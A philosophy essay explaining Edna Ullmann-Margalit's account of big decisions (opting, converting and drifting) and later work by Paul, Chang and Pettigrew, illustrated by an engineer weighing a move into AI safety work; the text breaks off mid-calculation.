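# Opting, converting and drifting: how people make life-changing decisions, and how they enter and leave AI safety work

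## Small, ordinary and big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1946–2010) used the phrase "big decision" for a personal decision likely to change the core beliefs and values of the person who makes it. Changing careers can be one. A 38-year-old engineer, for example, might have spent twelve years building payment systems for a bank. She likes the work, earns well and can see her next two promotions. A research group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour has now offered her a job at two thirds of her salary. She can live on that, but she hesitates because two friends who made the same move some years ago now care about different things. They lose sleep over questions that used to bore them, and they have little interest in the seniority they once prized. She expects to change in much the same way. If she does, she will judge her decision by standards she does not yet hold.

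Ullmann-Margalit thought that the standard theory of rational choice fits most decisions but fails for this kind. She distinguished three ways people go through such changes. In opting, a person knows that the decision is big and believes that she has a real choice. In converting, she knows that her life is about to change but feels that no other course is open. In drifting, her life changes through decisions that each seemed small at the time. The engineer is close to opting, but that may not be true of most people who take up AI safety work, or of most who give it up. How they came to the change affects what they can say in defence of the lives they now lead.

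AI safety work is paid or sustained work meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Researchers try to make AI models pursue the aims their developers intend, study how the models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and design safeguards in case a model misbehaves. Policy staff draft standards and advise governments. Other people recruit, teach newcomers, run the organisations or decide on grants. Taking up such work need not be a big decision. A specialist who tests banks' security by breaking into their networks may start doing the same for an AI company without changing in any way that matters to her.

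Ullmann-Margalit's essay on big decisions took twenty years to reach its final form. She gave a colloquium on "Opting: The Case of Big Decisions" on 13 March 1985, according to *Edna Ullmann-Margalit*, the page on her at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. The institute published the text, *Opting*, in its 1984/85 yearbook, and it is free to read online. In November 2005 she circulated *Big Decisions*, a nineteen-page discussion paper, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She had by then added converting and drifting to the title; in Berlin she had introduced drifting only near the end, as "one more notion". The Royal Institute of Philosophy published the authoritative version, *Big Decisions*, in 2006. She dedicated it to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, with whom she had worked out some of the ideas. In 2017, after her death, Cass Sunstein and Avishai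 Margalit reprinted it in *Normal Rationality*, a collection of her papers, and Pettigrew's review called it the highlight of the book. Ji (2026) still uses her terms in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that people who follow an AI system's recommendation of a profession may look as if they are opting when they are closer to drifting.

### Ordinary decisions

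Decision theory is the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and its central rule is to maximise expected utility. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number for how much she values it (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total is the rational one. The writer of a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, explains the rule through a walk to a friend's house, with or without an umbrella. Suppose that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 10 the walker gives 4 to having the umbrella in the rain, 6 to carrying it for nothing, 0 to a soaking and 10 to a dry walk with free hands. Then:

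- umbrella: (0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 6) = 5.4
- no umbrella: (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7.0

She should leave it at home. If the chance of rain rises to 60 per cent, the totals become 4.8 and 4.0, and she should take it. The options tie at 50 per cent.

Not everyone accepts the rule. A cautious walker might prefer maximin, which means taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She would carry the umbrella even at 30 per cent, since 4 beats 0. But she too needs to give each outcome a value first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes this point in explaining why life-changing choices cause trouble for every kind of decision procedure. A further assumption, which is safe enough for umbrellas to go unstated, is that the walker will care about dry clothes as much in the street as she did in the hall.

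For a fuller account of what makes an act rational, Ullmann-Margalit drew on the social theorist Jon Elster's *The Nature and Scope of Rational-Choice Explanation* (1988). In her summary, an act is rational if it is the best way to satisfy a person's full set of desires, given the person's beliefs, and those beliefs rest on the optimal amount of evidence. The beliefs must be consistent with one another, and so must the desires.

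A person can fall short of this standard in several ways. Suppose the engineer were only deciding between her own bank and a rival across the street. She could take the job that is worse by her own standards. She could believe a rumour about the rival's finances that its published accounts contradict. She could stop asking questions too soon, or go on asking until both offers lapse. Or her desires could run in a circle, so that she prefers high pay to short hours, short hours to interesting work, and interesting work to high pay, in which case she has no best option. The account sets no standard for the desires themselves. Someone who wants above all to own every bottle cap made in Belgium counts as rational if they pursue that goal efficiently. Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires against which a person's acts count as rational or irrational. The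 engineer's base doesn't change when she chooses between two banks, and the standard account works well there.

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory with Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects, while other laws apply at the scales of atoms and outer space. She suggested that decision theory likewise fits middle-sized decisions, and in 2006 she added "and to them only", a restriction she had not stated in Berlin. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because physicists have theories of the very small and the very large from which they can derive Newton's laws as approximations, and Ullmann-Margalit had no comparable theory of decisions. She claimed that the two extremes may need separate treatment, and she began with small decisions.

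### Small decisions

In the Berlin text, somebody offers you a bowl of sweets that look identical. You may take only one, you would rather have one than none, and you have no reason to prefer one over another. The book printing of *Big Decisions* (2007) replaces the sweets with bottles of Coke and tins of Campbell's soup on a supermarket shelf. If choosing means taking something for a reason, and having a reason presupposes a preference, then nobody can choose among the tins. Leibniz had reached the same conclusion about things that are "absolutely indifferent". An expected-utility theorist will reply that the shopper may take any tin, since their expected utilities are equal, but this doesn't explain how she ends up taking a particular one.

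In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, she picks, meaning that she takes one of several options when there is no reason to prefer any of them over the others. They introduced the term in "Picking and Choosing", published in *Social Research*'s 1977 issue *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, which Morgenbesser guest-edited. Hopes for the field were high at the time, and another contributor to the issue argued that decision theory had made ethics part of the general theory of rational behaviour.

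A small decision, in this sense, can have large consequences. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) separates several situations in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought it rational to pick. In one, as with the tins, the outcome doesn't matter. In another, two doors look alike, and you may keep the treasure behind one of them if you open the right door. The outcome matters a lot, but you have no reason to prefer either door. In a third, a traveller could compare forty hotels and find reasons to choose one, but finding them would take more effort than they are worth, so she picks. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* adds that people may end up picking in the voting booth.

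Pettigrew highlights a way of coping found in much of Ullmann-Margalit's later work, the second-order decision, which is a decision about how to decide. For example, a shopper who meets the same shelf every week can decide once and for all to take the left-hand tin. She can have an excellent reason to do this, because it saves her from dithering. But her habit is a problem for the theory of revealed preference, according to which people's choices reveal their preferences. An observer who saw her take the left-hand tin fifty times in a row would conclude that she preferred it, when she adopted the habit because she had no preference.

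At the end of their 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested, only as a possibility, that picking "underlies the very core of our being what we are". Ben-Menahem regards this as the crux of the paper. The thought is that people draw their reasons from preferences and principles they already have, so the most basic of these can have no reasons behind them. If that is right, the smallest and largest decisions both involve picking.

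The suggestion that the engineer's decision resembles picking seems wrong at first. The shopper is indifferent between the tins, so a ten-pence coupon on one of them will settle the choice. An extra ten pounds a month from the bank would bring the engineer no nearer to a decision, because she has strong reasons on both sides and does not know how to weigh them. If anything in her case resembles picking, it must be how she comes to hold the standards by which she weighs those reasons. The Berlin text gives this suggestion only limited support, since Ullmann-Margalit put picking and opting at opposite ends of her scale and wrote that one expects people to opt for reasons.

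### Big decisions

OUPblog's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* uses grocery shopping to illustrate small, ordinary and big decisions. Picking one box of corn flakes from many is a small decision. Writing the week's shopping list is an ordinary one, since the shopper has stable tastes, a budget and a fair idea of prices. She would face a big decision if she could exchange her own tastes and habits for those of a friend from another culture, or if spending time with the friend's family would gradually have that effect. The post suggests that many people would find it out of place to settle this by adding up costs and benefits. Ullmann-Margalit's explanation is that the shopper would have to do so using the tastes she is about to lose.

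So a decision can be momentous without being big. A couple who take on a thirty-year mortgage may never again commit so much money at once, yet they may still want the same things afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit also excluded decisions that people make as part of an office they hold, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's to pass a death sentence, because these mainly affect other people's lives. But she tentatively included some career choices, such as that of a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the researcher Shahar Hechtlinger likewise names a big career change alongside emigration and parenthood.

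The engineer could still try the umbrella method. By her present values, staying at the bank might score 7 and moving 5. By the values she expects to have after some years in the new post, staying might score 4 and moving 8. Both calculations are correct, and no better forecast of her salary or working hours would make them agree. This difficulty underlies Ullmann-Margalit's claim that big decisions cannot be justified in the usual way.

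Most current discussion of such choices starts from a later book, *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul. In Paul's sense, an experience is transformative if it both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without going through it, and alters her core preferences. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, introduces the idea with Dracula, who offers you your only chance to become a vampire. Her standard example is having a child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argued that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them do not decide rationally, whichever way they decide. Ullmann-Margalit and Paul describe many of the same cases, and each allows for what the other stresses. Paul emphasises not knowing what the experience is like, which would leave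 the engineer unable to assign a value to moving. Ullmann-Margalit emphasises a change in the basis of judgement, so on her account the engineer could assign every value and still have two sets of values, one from before the change and one from after it.

The difference matters when the engineer looks for help. Some of Paul's critics hold that people can learn a good deal about an experience from similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has looked after a much younger sibling and so has some idea of what being a parent is like. Similarly, the engineer could question her two friends closely, or spend a month of unpaid leave with the research group. She might then have a clear idea of the work, and even of how it would change her, but still not know which of her two sets of values she should use to decide.

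## Opting: a big decision made knowingly

The engineer is in what Ullmann-Margalit called an opting situation if her decision meets four conditions. It is likely to transform her core beliefs and values. It is practically irrevocable. She knows both facts and believes the choice is really hers. The option she turns down remains part of her later account of her life. Ullmann-Margalit set out these conditions in the Berlin text, and Ben-Menahem lists the same four in a summary of the version published two decades later.

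### The change and the point of no return

Ullmann-Margalit began explaining the first condition with loose expressions such as "life project" and "inner core", which she found suggestive, and then narrowed them. A person who opts is likely to come out with significantly different beliefs and different utilities (how much she values things). A higher standard of living is not enough. The slow change that comes with age, to which every choice contributes a little, does not count either, because opting involves a fairly abrupt break. Ullmann-Margalit compared it to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces. The engineer would notice different things in the news and count different things as evidence, rather than just revise an opinion or two about AI.

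Sunstein's *Deciding to Opt* (2023) describes the core as our conception of our identity and what we care most about. His examples include becoming a monk, changing nationality and getting divorced. This description of the core leaves out beliefs about the world, which matters in marginal cases. Suppose the engineer came to believe that advanced AI was far more dangerous than she had thought, but still wanted the same things. Her core, in Sunstein's sense, would hardly have changed, despite the large change in her beliefs. She would not quite fit Ullmann-Margalit's description either, since it covers beliefs and values together.

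The turning point must also result from the person's own choice. Ullmann-Margalit therefore excluded accidents, deaths in the family, stock-market crashes and being drafted into a war. In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) points out that such events can also transform people, and suggests that being fired by Apple transformed Steve Jobs. She adds that choosing an event can alter its effect. Military training, for example, may affect a volunteer differently from a conscript. That is some reason to treat chosen changes separately, but unchosen events often lead to decisions. A man who is called up has not opted for anything, but he may then have to choose between the army, prison and exile, and that choice could meet all four conditions.

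Chang also distinguishes cases where a later event or experience transforms the person from cases where the choice itself does, as it might when a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up a life of luxury to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. Chang notes that Ullmann-Margalit did not draw this distinction, and takes her to have later events in mind. If so, the engineer still has her old values on the day she signs the contract and loses them over the following months or years.

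The second condition is irrevocability. Someone who opts takes a road that, "as from a certain point, is one way only", beyond which going back is either impossible or requires far too great a sacrifice. Strictly speaking, nobody can undo anything. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a raised arm, which one can lower but not "unraise". In *Big Decisions* she added a reference to the sleepwalking scene in *Macbeth*, where Lady Macbeth says that what's done cannot be undone. In everyday life, though, people apologise, pay compensation or go back to where they were, with some sacrifice.

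Ullmann-Margalit also made what she called a conceptual point, that if a decision changes a person's core, the idea of going back on it may make no sense. The person may wish she were her old self again, just as she may wish she were a Rothschild, but neither is a real possibility.

This argument seems to prove too much. If a change of core is enough to rule out a return, every decision that meets the first condition also meets the second, making the second redundant. Yet Ullmann-Margalit treated the two as separate burdens when she described the small-step strategy, in which a person breaks a big decision into reversible trials. Getting one's old circumstances back is different from getting one's old self back. The bank might give the engineer her old desk and salary, but it could not make her want a promotion again.

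### Awareness and the shadow of the other option

The third condition is that the person sees the situation for what it is. Ullmann-Margalit divided this awareness into two beliefs:

- (a) I have a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives.
- (b) This choice will affect my core and is irrevocable.

The engineer can hold belief (b) without knowing whom she will become. In Berlin, Ullmann-Margalit wrote that people who opt cannot foretell what their new outlook will be. But in a note to *Big Decisions* she described a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He had foreseen the change fairly well, but not that he would be content with it. Both he and someone with no idea how they will change can hold belief (b), since each expects the change to be deep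 and lasting.

The fourth condition is the shadow presence of the rejected option. A fair account of a person's life can usually leave out the flats she did not rent and the jobs she did not take. But Ullmann-Margalit thought that after opting, a person includes the rejected option in her own account of her life and may judge her life's success against it. She wrote in the published version, which Ben-Menahem quotes, that "the choice not made casts a lingering shadow".

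Ullmann-Margalit allowed that this condition might follow from the other three. Nobody can check it when the decision is made, so it works better as a typical after-effect than as a test. If the engineer took the new job with both beliefs in mind but had forgotten the bank ten years later, it would be odd to conclude that she had never opted.

There is also some reason to doubt that the effect is regular. A contributor to the website Edge recalls experiments in which people were more satisfied with decisions they could not reverse, because they concentrated on the good features and ignored the bad. People did not expect this, and strongly preferred to keep the chance to change their minds. A rejected option might fade in the same way once it is no longer available. But experimenters cannot assign people life-changing decisions, so it is hard to know how far the finding applies to opting.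 Nor does satisfaction show that the rejected option has faded, since the engineer could be entirely satisfied and still often think of the bank with relief.

More recent research supports parts of this list. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) describes a framework for transformative decisions that researchers drew from personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles. Its five dimensions are conflicting considerations, change of self, uncertainty about what the outcome will be like to experience, irreversibility and risk. Change of self and irreversibility match Ullmann-Margalit's first two conditions, but her other two, awareness and shadow presence, have no counterpart. Unlike her definition, the framework lets the dimensions vary in importance from one decision to another.

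### Two beliefs, four combinations

Ullmann-Margalit arrived at converting and drifting by removing one of the two beliefs from opting.

| | Believes (b): the choice is core-affecting and irrevocable | Does not believe (b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes (a): I have a genuine choice** | Opting | Drifting |
| **Does not believe (a)** | Converting | (no name) |

Belief (a) is about something slightly different in opting than in drifting. Someone who opts believes that she can choose between two lives, while someone who drifts believes only that she can choose at each small step.

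Ullmann-Margalit did not discuss the fourth combination, but people who fit it are easy to find. Suppose the engineer's bank tells her to start checking the AI systems it buys. It doesn't occur to her to refuse, and the work looks like any other assignment. Three years later she has the same preoccupations as her two friends. She could have refused or resigned, which distinguishes her case from an accident, but she didn't see that she had a choice or that anything large was at stake. Many people who go into the family business or stay in the family religion may belong here too. They could easily outnumber people who opt.

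The table is too coarse about belief (b), which combines the belief that the decision will change me with the belief that I cannot reverse it. A person may hold the first without the second. If the engineer expects the job to change her but thinks she can always go back, she lacks belief (b) and so belongs in the drifting cell. But she is hardly drifting, since she knows that the decision is big.

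Belief (a) has a smaller problem. Ullmann-Margalit first wrote of "viable" alternatives, but when describing converts she wrote of "equally viable" ones. The first wording is better, because a person can have a genuine choice between two lives even if she thinks one of them is clearly worse.

### Two new lives, or a new life and the old one

Ullmann-Margalit distinguished two forms of opting. In opting (A, B), a person chooses between two new lives. In opting (Yes, No), she chooses between a new life and the one she already has, as the engineer does. The Choice of Heracles, a parable by the Sophist Prodicus that survives in Xenophon's paraphrase, is an old example of (A, B). Two women meet the young Heracles at a crossroads, and one offers him a life of ease, the other a life of effort and virtue. Ullmann-Margalit cited the parable in *Big Decisions*.

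The (Yes, No) form doesn't fit the definition neatly. Ullmann-Margalit described the general problem of opting as though each option would transform the person. That is true of Heracles, but if the engineer says no, her values may stay much the same, and she may get another offer next year. She has still faced an opting situation, because saying yes would have transformed her. Ullmann-Margalit also noted that a person who says no may not get quite the same life back, since she now lives it in the shadow of the one she refused.

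Ben-Menahem suggests adding a characteristic from William James, that big decisions are forced, in the sense that not deciding is itself a momentous decision. This fits an offer with a deadline, because the engineer turns it down if she lets it lapse. It fits less well when a person can put the decision off. A gifted student, for example, can keep up both the piano and physics for several years before either becomes impossible.

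### Testing the examples

Ullmann-Margalit offered her examples tentatively, and most of them are less clear than they look. Edward VIII gave up the British throne in 1936 to marry Wallis Simpson. Ullmann-Margalit excludes official decisions, and abdication is an official act, but he was also deciding about his own life, so the exclusion need not rule him out. He could not become king again. In his farewell broadcast he said the decision had been his alone, which suggests that he held belief (a). But he also said he had found it impossible to go on as king without the woman he loved, which sounds more like converting. The first condition is the most doubtful, because although his circumstances changed enormously, he gave up the throne for something he already valued more.

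The socialist Zionists who moved to Palestine in the 1920s are a similarly doubtful case of opting. They left everything behind to become, as Ullmann-Margalit put it, "the New Jews of their ideals". They knew the move would change them and wanted it to. But if they already held those ideals, part of the change had happened before they left. Whether they opted then depends on how much they had still to change, and years of farm labour may well have changed their outlook in ways their ideals had not prepared them for.

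In the Bible, Naomi urges her two widowed daughters-in-law to stay in Moab while she returns to Bethlehem. Orpah kisses her and turns back. Ruth refuses to leave Naomi, and swears that Naomi's people and God will be her own. Orpah's departure shows that Ruth had an alternative, so an onlooker may conclude that Ruth was opting. But Ruth begs Naomi to stop pressing her to leave, as though leaving were out of the question. If she felt that way, she lacked belief (a) and was converting.

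The young person who could become either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist comes closest to a clean case of (A, B), largely because Ullmann-Margalit stipulated that both careers were within reach. The difficulty is with belief (b), because a seventeen-year-old may understand that she cannot take up the concert piano at thirty but not realise that she is also choosing what she will come to care about. Ullmann-Margalit thought opting was rare, and wrote that a person might go through life without ever having to opt.

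### Reversible moves and mistaken beliefs

Suppose the bank promises to keep the engineer's post open for a year. Her decision now looks reversible, and for the first few months it is, because she could return as much the same person. If her values shift in the seventh month, she can still return but no longer wants to, and she may not notice when this happens. Ullmann-Margalit's phrase "as from a certain point" allows for a point of no return well after the decision. The right to return therefore protects the engineer only if she considers using it before she has changed. Whatever the bank has promised, she is close to opting if she signs knowing that the year may change her for good, and closer to drifting if she thinks of it as just a year away.

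The opposite case is a move that someone wrongly believes to be irreversible. One of Ullmann-Margalit's own examples, defecting from the Eastern bloc to the West, fits this description, though she could not have known it in 1985. Someone who defected that year had good reason to expect never to live at home again, but most of the borders opened within five years. Ullmann-Margalit's definition requires an opting situation to be a point of no return "as a matter of fact", as well as in the person's eyes. Taken strictly, this means that the events of 1989 retroactively turned some cases of opting into something else, which is hard to accept. It is more sensible to judge irrevocability by the prospects at the time of the decision.

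That repair doesn't help when the person is simply mistaken. The engineer may be convinced that the bank would never take her back, when one phone call would have shown her that it would. She holds both beliefs and weighs the decision exactly as a person who opts would, but one of the beliefs is false. The table places her under opting because it sorts people by belief alone, while the full definition excludes her. The table is the better guide to how she decided, but the facts about the bank matter more for judging what she gave up.

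### One act, several modes

The same outward act can belong to any of the modes, because they depend on what the person believes. Ullmann-Margalit gave the example of Jews who became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, as Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler did, or to improve their children's prospects, as the composer Felix Mendelssohn's father did. She thought such a change of religion could be an ordinary decision and occasionally a case of opting. She read Pascal's wager as an attempt to argue unbelievers into opting for the Catholic faith, and St Paul is one of her models of a conversion experience. A person can also drift into a religion. A man might go to church at Christmas to please his wife, then go on most Sundays, then join the choir, and finally ask for baptism because the priest has suggested it and he sees no reason not to. Years later, he might find that his faith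 governs most of what he does.

Ullmann-Margalit acknowledged that an onlooker may be unable to tell opting from converting, even though they are quite different for the person concerned. She added that calling an act a defection or an immigration does not settle which it was. The same is true of changing jobs. Three engineers could leave the same bank for the same research group in the same week. One has spent months weighing the life she has against the one she might have. Another has read about the dangers of AI and feels that she can't do anything else. The third wanted a change of project and liked the people who interviewed her. An onlooker could tell them apart only by finding out what each of them believed when she signed her contract.

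## Can opting be rational?

The engineer who spends months weighing her two possible lives seems to be doing what a rational person should. Ullmann-Margalit expected most people to think so at first. On this view, more is at stake than in an ordinary decision, so a person who opts should collect more evidence, consider the alternatives more carefully and, if anything, be more rational than usual. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people actually handle big decisions more carelessly than ordinary ones, though she did not know how good it was. Some people she asked thought care was the wrong ideal, and that after a certain amount of fact-finding one should follow one's gut. She wanted to know whether care is enough to make opting rational.

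### The argument from the rationality base

Ullmann-Margalit imagined a conscientious, fully informed person with consistent beliefs and desires. This person chooses the option that best satisfies those desires, allowing for what she now believes about her own future in each case. Nobody could do better. Then the change comes, and she has a new set of beliefs and desires, which may be as consistent as the old set but conflicts with it. The argument that this makes trouble for rational choice has four steps:

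1. An act is rational or irrational only relative to a rationality base.
2. Opting replaces the person's rationality base with a different one.
3. She cannot know in advance what the new base will be.
4. So neither base has authority over the choice. She is about to lose the old one, and she cannot yet consult the new one.

In the Berlin text, Ullmann-Margalit relied mostly on the ignorance of the person opting, who has to choose between unknown rationality bases from within "the prison of his present rationality base". In the 2006 version, which Ben-Menahem quotes, she kept this point, describing opting as a gamble on one's future self. She also gave more prominence to a different difficulty, that the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities", so it is unclear by whose standards to assess it.

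People revise their beliefs and values all the time, and decision theorists can account for that. To explain the claim that opting is different because it replaces the whole base, Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three levels at which a change can happen.

The lowest level consists of particular probabilities and utilities. Suppose the engineer thinks the research group has a 50 per cent chance of closing if it loses its main grant, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. She puts the chance of losing the grant at 20 per cent, so the chance of closure is (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1), or 18 per cent. Then she hears a rumour and raises the chance of losing the grant to 60 per cent. The chance of closure becomes (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1), or 34 per cent. A single rumour may change many of her beliefs, but she can calculate each new probability from her old ones and the one belief that changed. The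 philosopher Richard Jeffrey called his rules for such changes probability kinematics.

The canons of rationality, such as the rule to maximise expected utility, are at the highest level. Ullmann-Margalit took her example of a change at this level from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn argued that scientists may judge theories by different canons before and after a revolution, so he asked whether a scientific revolution can be rational at all.

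Ullmann-Margalit placed opting at the level in between, which concerns how a person forms her beliefs and values: what she notices, what she treats as evidence, and how she connects one thing with another. After two years with the research group, the engineer might have revised the 50 and the 10 per cent, the chance of losing the grant, and her view of what closure would mean and whether it matters. She could not have calculated the new scheme from the old one, because so many figures and links between them would have changed at once. Yet she might still maximise expected utility as before.

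Ullmann-Margalit's choice of the middle level is understandable. If opting changed only particular figures, the engineer could work out the result beforehand, and the case would pose no problem for standard theory. Most people who emigrate or switch careers go on reasoning much as they did, so a change in the canons themselves is implausible for them. But her main support for the middle level was the comparison with a gestalt switch, which also weakens her case. Someone who has come to see two faces in a drawing can usually still see the vase. If the engineer can remember, years later, why a promotion once mattered to her, she can compare the two lives with some understanding of both, though only after the change has happened.

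The conclusion that neither base has authority also needs more support than the earlier steps provide. Ullmann-Margalit took from Elster the view that an act's rationality depends on the beliefs and desires a person has when she acts. The engineer has only one set of these when she signs the contract. If her values change, the rationality of her later acts will depend on the new set, but it does not follow that the rationality of signing depends on neither. That conclusion requires the further premise that people choosing a way of life should take account of the standards they will have when they live it. This premise is plausible, but it is an addition to decision theory, and much of the later debate is about whether to accept it.

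### What a person can know beforehand

The man who became the boring parent he had feared, and was happy, had foreseen most of the change. His case does not fit the claim that nobody can know her new base in advance, and some evidence suggests he is not unusual. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* describes a comparison by Mathony and Messerli of how well people predict their own happiness after transformative and non-transformative experiences. People were wrong about as often in both cases. This is only partly reassuring, because they may have been wrong often in both, and because it is easier to predict how happy one will be than what one will care about.

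When the engineer can't predict her later values, she can still assign probabilities to them. Richard Pettigrew takes this approach, and his account of choosing between a present and a future self is the most developed reply to Ullmann-Margalit. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the approach with parenthood. If 40 per cent of parents like you value having children at 2 and the other 60 per cent value it at 4, your expected value is (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 4) = 3.2. The calculation depends on finding enough people like you. The engineer's two friends are a poor sample, particularly if she knows nobody who tried the work and went back to banking.

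Paul objects that a person who decides from statistics about others, without imagining the life for herself, isn't deciding authentically. Chang answers that a person can use other people's testimony without blindly following it. The engineer might believe everything her friends tell her and still decline because she doesn't want to take the risk.

Sometimes an unknown can't change which option is better. In another example from Strohmaier and Messerli, based on work by Reuter and Messerli, a couple's decision depends on whether the partner wants a child (with a weight of 0.4), money (0.35), and what being a parent will be like (0.25). The partner wants a child, and money counts equally for both options. Leaving out the unknown experience, having a child scores (0.4 × 1) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the experience completely favoured childlessness,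 not having a child would score only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

The weights might change too, which is the kind of change Ullmann-Margalit had in mind. Reuter and Messerli surveyed people with and without children and found that the two groups gave similar weights. That is some evidence that parenthood, the standard example in this field, changes a person's rationality base less than philosophers suppose. The evidence is not strong, because the two sets of answers came from different people, who could give "money" the same weight while wanting it for quite different reasons. Chituc and colleagues also found that people gave the experience little weight because it was hard to evaluate, even though they cared about it.

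The case is harder when a person cannot even list the possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that this is what makes transformative choices unusual. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had not known existed, one that still lets her function reasonably well. Or she may find that how much she enjoys her child's company depends on how sociable the child is, which she had never considered. Steele and Stefánsson call such discoveries awareness growth. The engineer can expect to make some such discoveries without knowing what they will be.

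Steele and Stefánsson propose that she add a column to the decision table for whatever she has not thought of, and give it a value like any other. To find the value, she asks how someone exactly like her, only more aware, would judge the outcome. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this person would value it at 8 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at 3, she should now value it at (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 3) = 6.5. This average is correct only under certain conditions, one of which is that becoming more aware doesn't change how likely she thinks the events are. She can base the percentages on similar decisions in the past. Steele and Stefánsson think people can do better than follow other writers' suggestion to assume that the unexpected is always bad. A person might judge from experience, for instance, that surprises in career changes are sometimes moderately good and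 sometimes moderately bad.

This answers the problem of ignorance well, and it makes the claim that the new base is unknowable seem exaggerated. It works less well when the person's values change along with her awareness. Steele and Stefánsson then advise deferring only to future selves who are more enlightened. But suppose the engineer loses interest in promotion after two years among people who care nothing for it. She may later think she learned what matters, while her present self may think she just picked up her colleagues' opinions. To apply the advice, she would already have to know which self is right.

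### Whose values should count?

Even a perfect forecast would not have settled what the man with the boring friends should do. Ullmann-Margalit tells his story in a note to *Big Decisions*, where she calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. She explains the puzzle in terms of second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Old Person wanted his evenings free, and he also wanted not to become someone who was happy to give them up. New Person had the preferences that Old Person had dreaded, and approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answered the question of whether he opted correctly with further questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

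Strohmaier and Messerli credit Ullmann-Margalit with the view that a person in this position should decide by second-order preferences. She claims less than that in the note, and the story is a counterexample to that view, because the man's second-order preferences changed along with the others. Strohmaier and Messerli make the same objection. In the next note, Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes her concern, which she calls personality identity, from the usual philosophical question of what makes someone the same person over time, so she does not mean that Old Person and New Person are literally two people.

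Chang thinks that standard decision theory can handle the case. In her view, people should choose by their present preferences, provided that these take account of what they expect to prefer later. Suppose you want to remain childless, mainly because of your career. You talk to friends who felt the same way and had children anyway, and you look up how often parents' attitudes to work change. You learn that you might well be ecstatic as a parent. You might then prefer to take the risk, or just prefer childlessness less strongly. If you learned instead that you would be miserable but would deceive yourself about it, you might want a child even less. How much this changes your preferences depends on what you are like now, such as whether you are cautious or a daredevil. Once you have taken it all into account, you can act on the preference you have.

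Choosing by present preferences need not depend on the present self being the real one, although it seems to in some cases. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would drive him mad, and nobody thinks the mad Ulysses should have had a say. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman is a closer comparison to parenthood, because his older self will be different but not mad. He is a socialist who expects to inherit land and grow conservative, so he signs a contract, revocable only by his wife, to give the land to the peasants. As Chang notes, Parfit seems to treat the young man as the real one. She does not need that assumption for parenthood, where neither self is more real than the other. Choosing by present preferences can simply be the default rule, since people's preferences change throughout their lives and they have to decide at some point.

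As Chang's reply shows, the rationality-base argument overlooks that the engineer does have a base when she signs, and that it can include everything she has learned about the next one. Her informed preference may still be hard to identify. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit describes how the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth tried to decide whether to move to another university. Halfway through a balance sheet of pros and cons, Ellsworth realized that it was not coming out right and that she would have to get some pluses onto the other side. She evidently had a preference that she had not written down.

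The reply doesn't settle how much the engineer ought to care about her later self. If she despises the person she would become, her informed preference may be to stay at the bank, even though she would be delighted with the new life. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a man who learns that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He resents this so much that he saves less money to make sure he can't. By Chang's rule he may be rational, but many people will feel that he has wronged himself.

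### Weighing the two selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from the idea that no single self has the right to decide alone. In one of his examples, Aneri can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values self-direction a little less than conformity. Conservation work would suit her current values, and she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and would then be slightly better suited to her work than she would have been in conservation. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew compares a person in this position to a collective. The present self has the power to decide but will soon pass it on, and owes something to the selves who must live with the result. It may also owe something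 to past selves whose sacrifices made its position possible.

The method is to take a weighted average of how the different selves value each option. Leave past selves aside, and give the engineer a fresh set of scores. Her present self values staying at the bank at 6 and switching at 4. If she switches, her later self will value having done so at 9. If she stays, her later self will value staying at 6. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, between 0 and 1, so that the later self has the weight 1 − *w*. Then:

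- staying: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- switching: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

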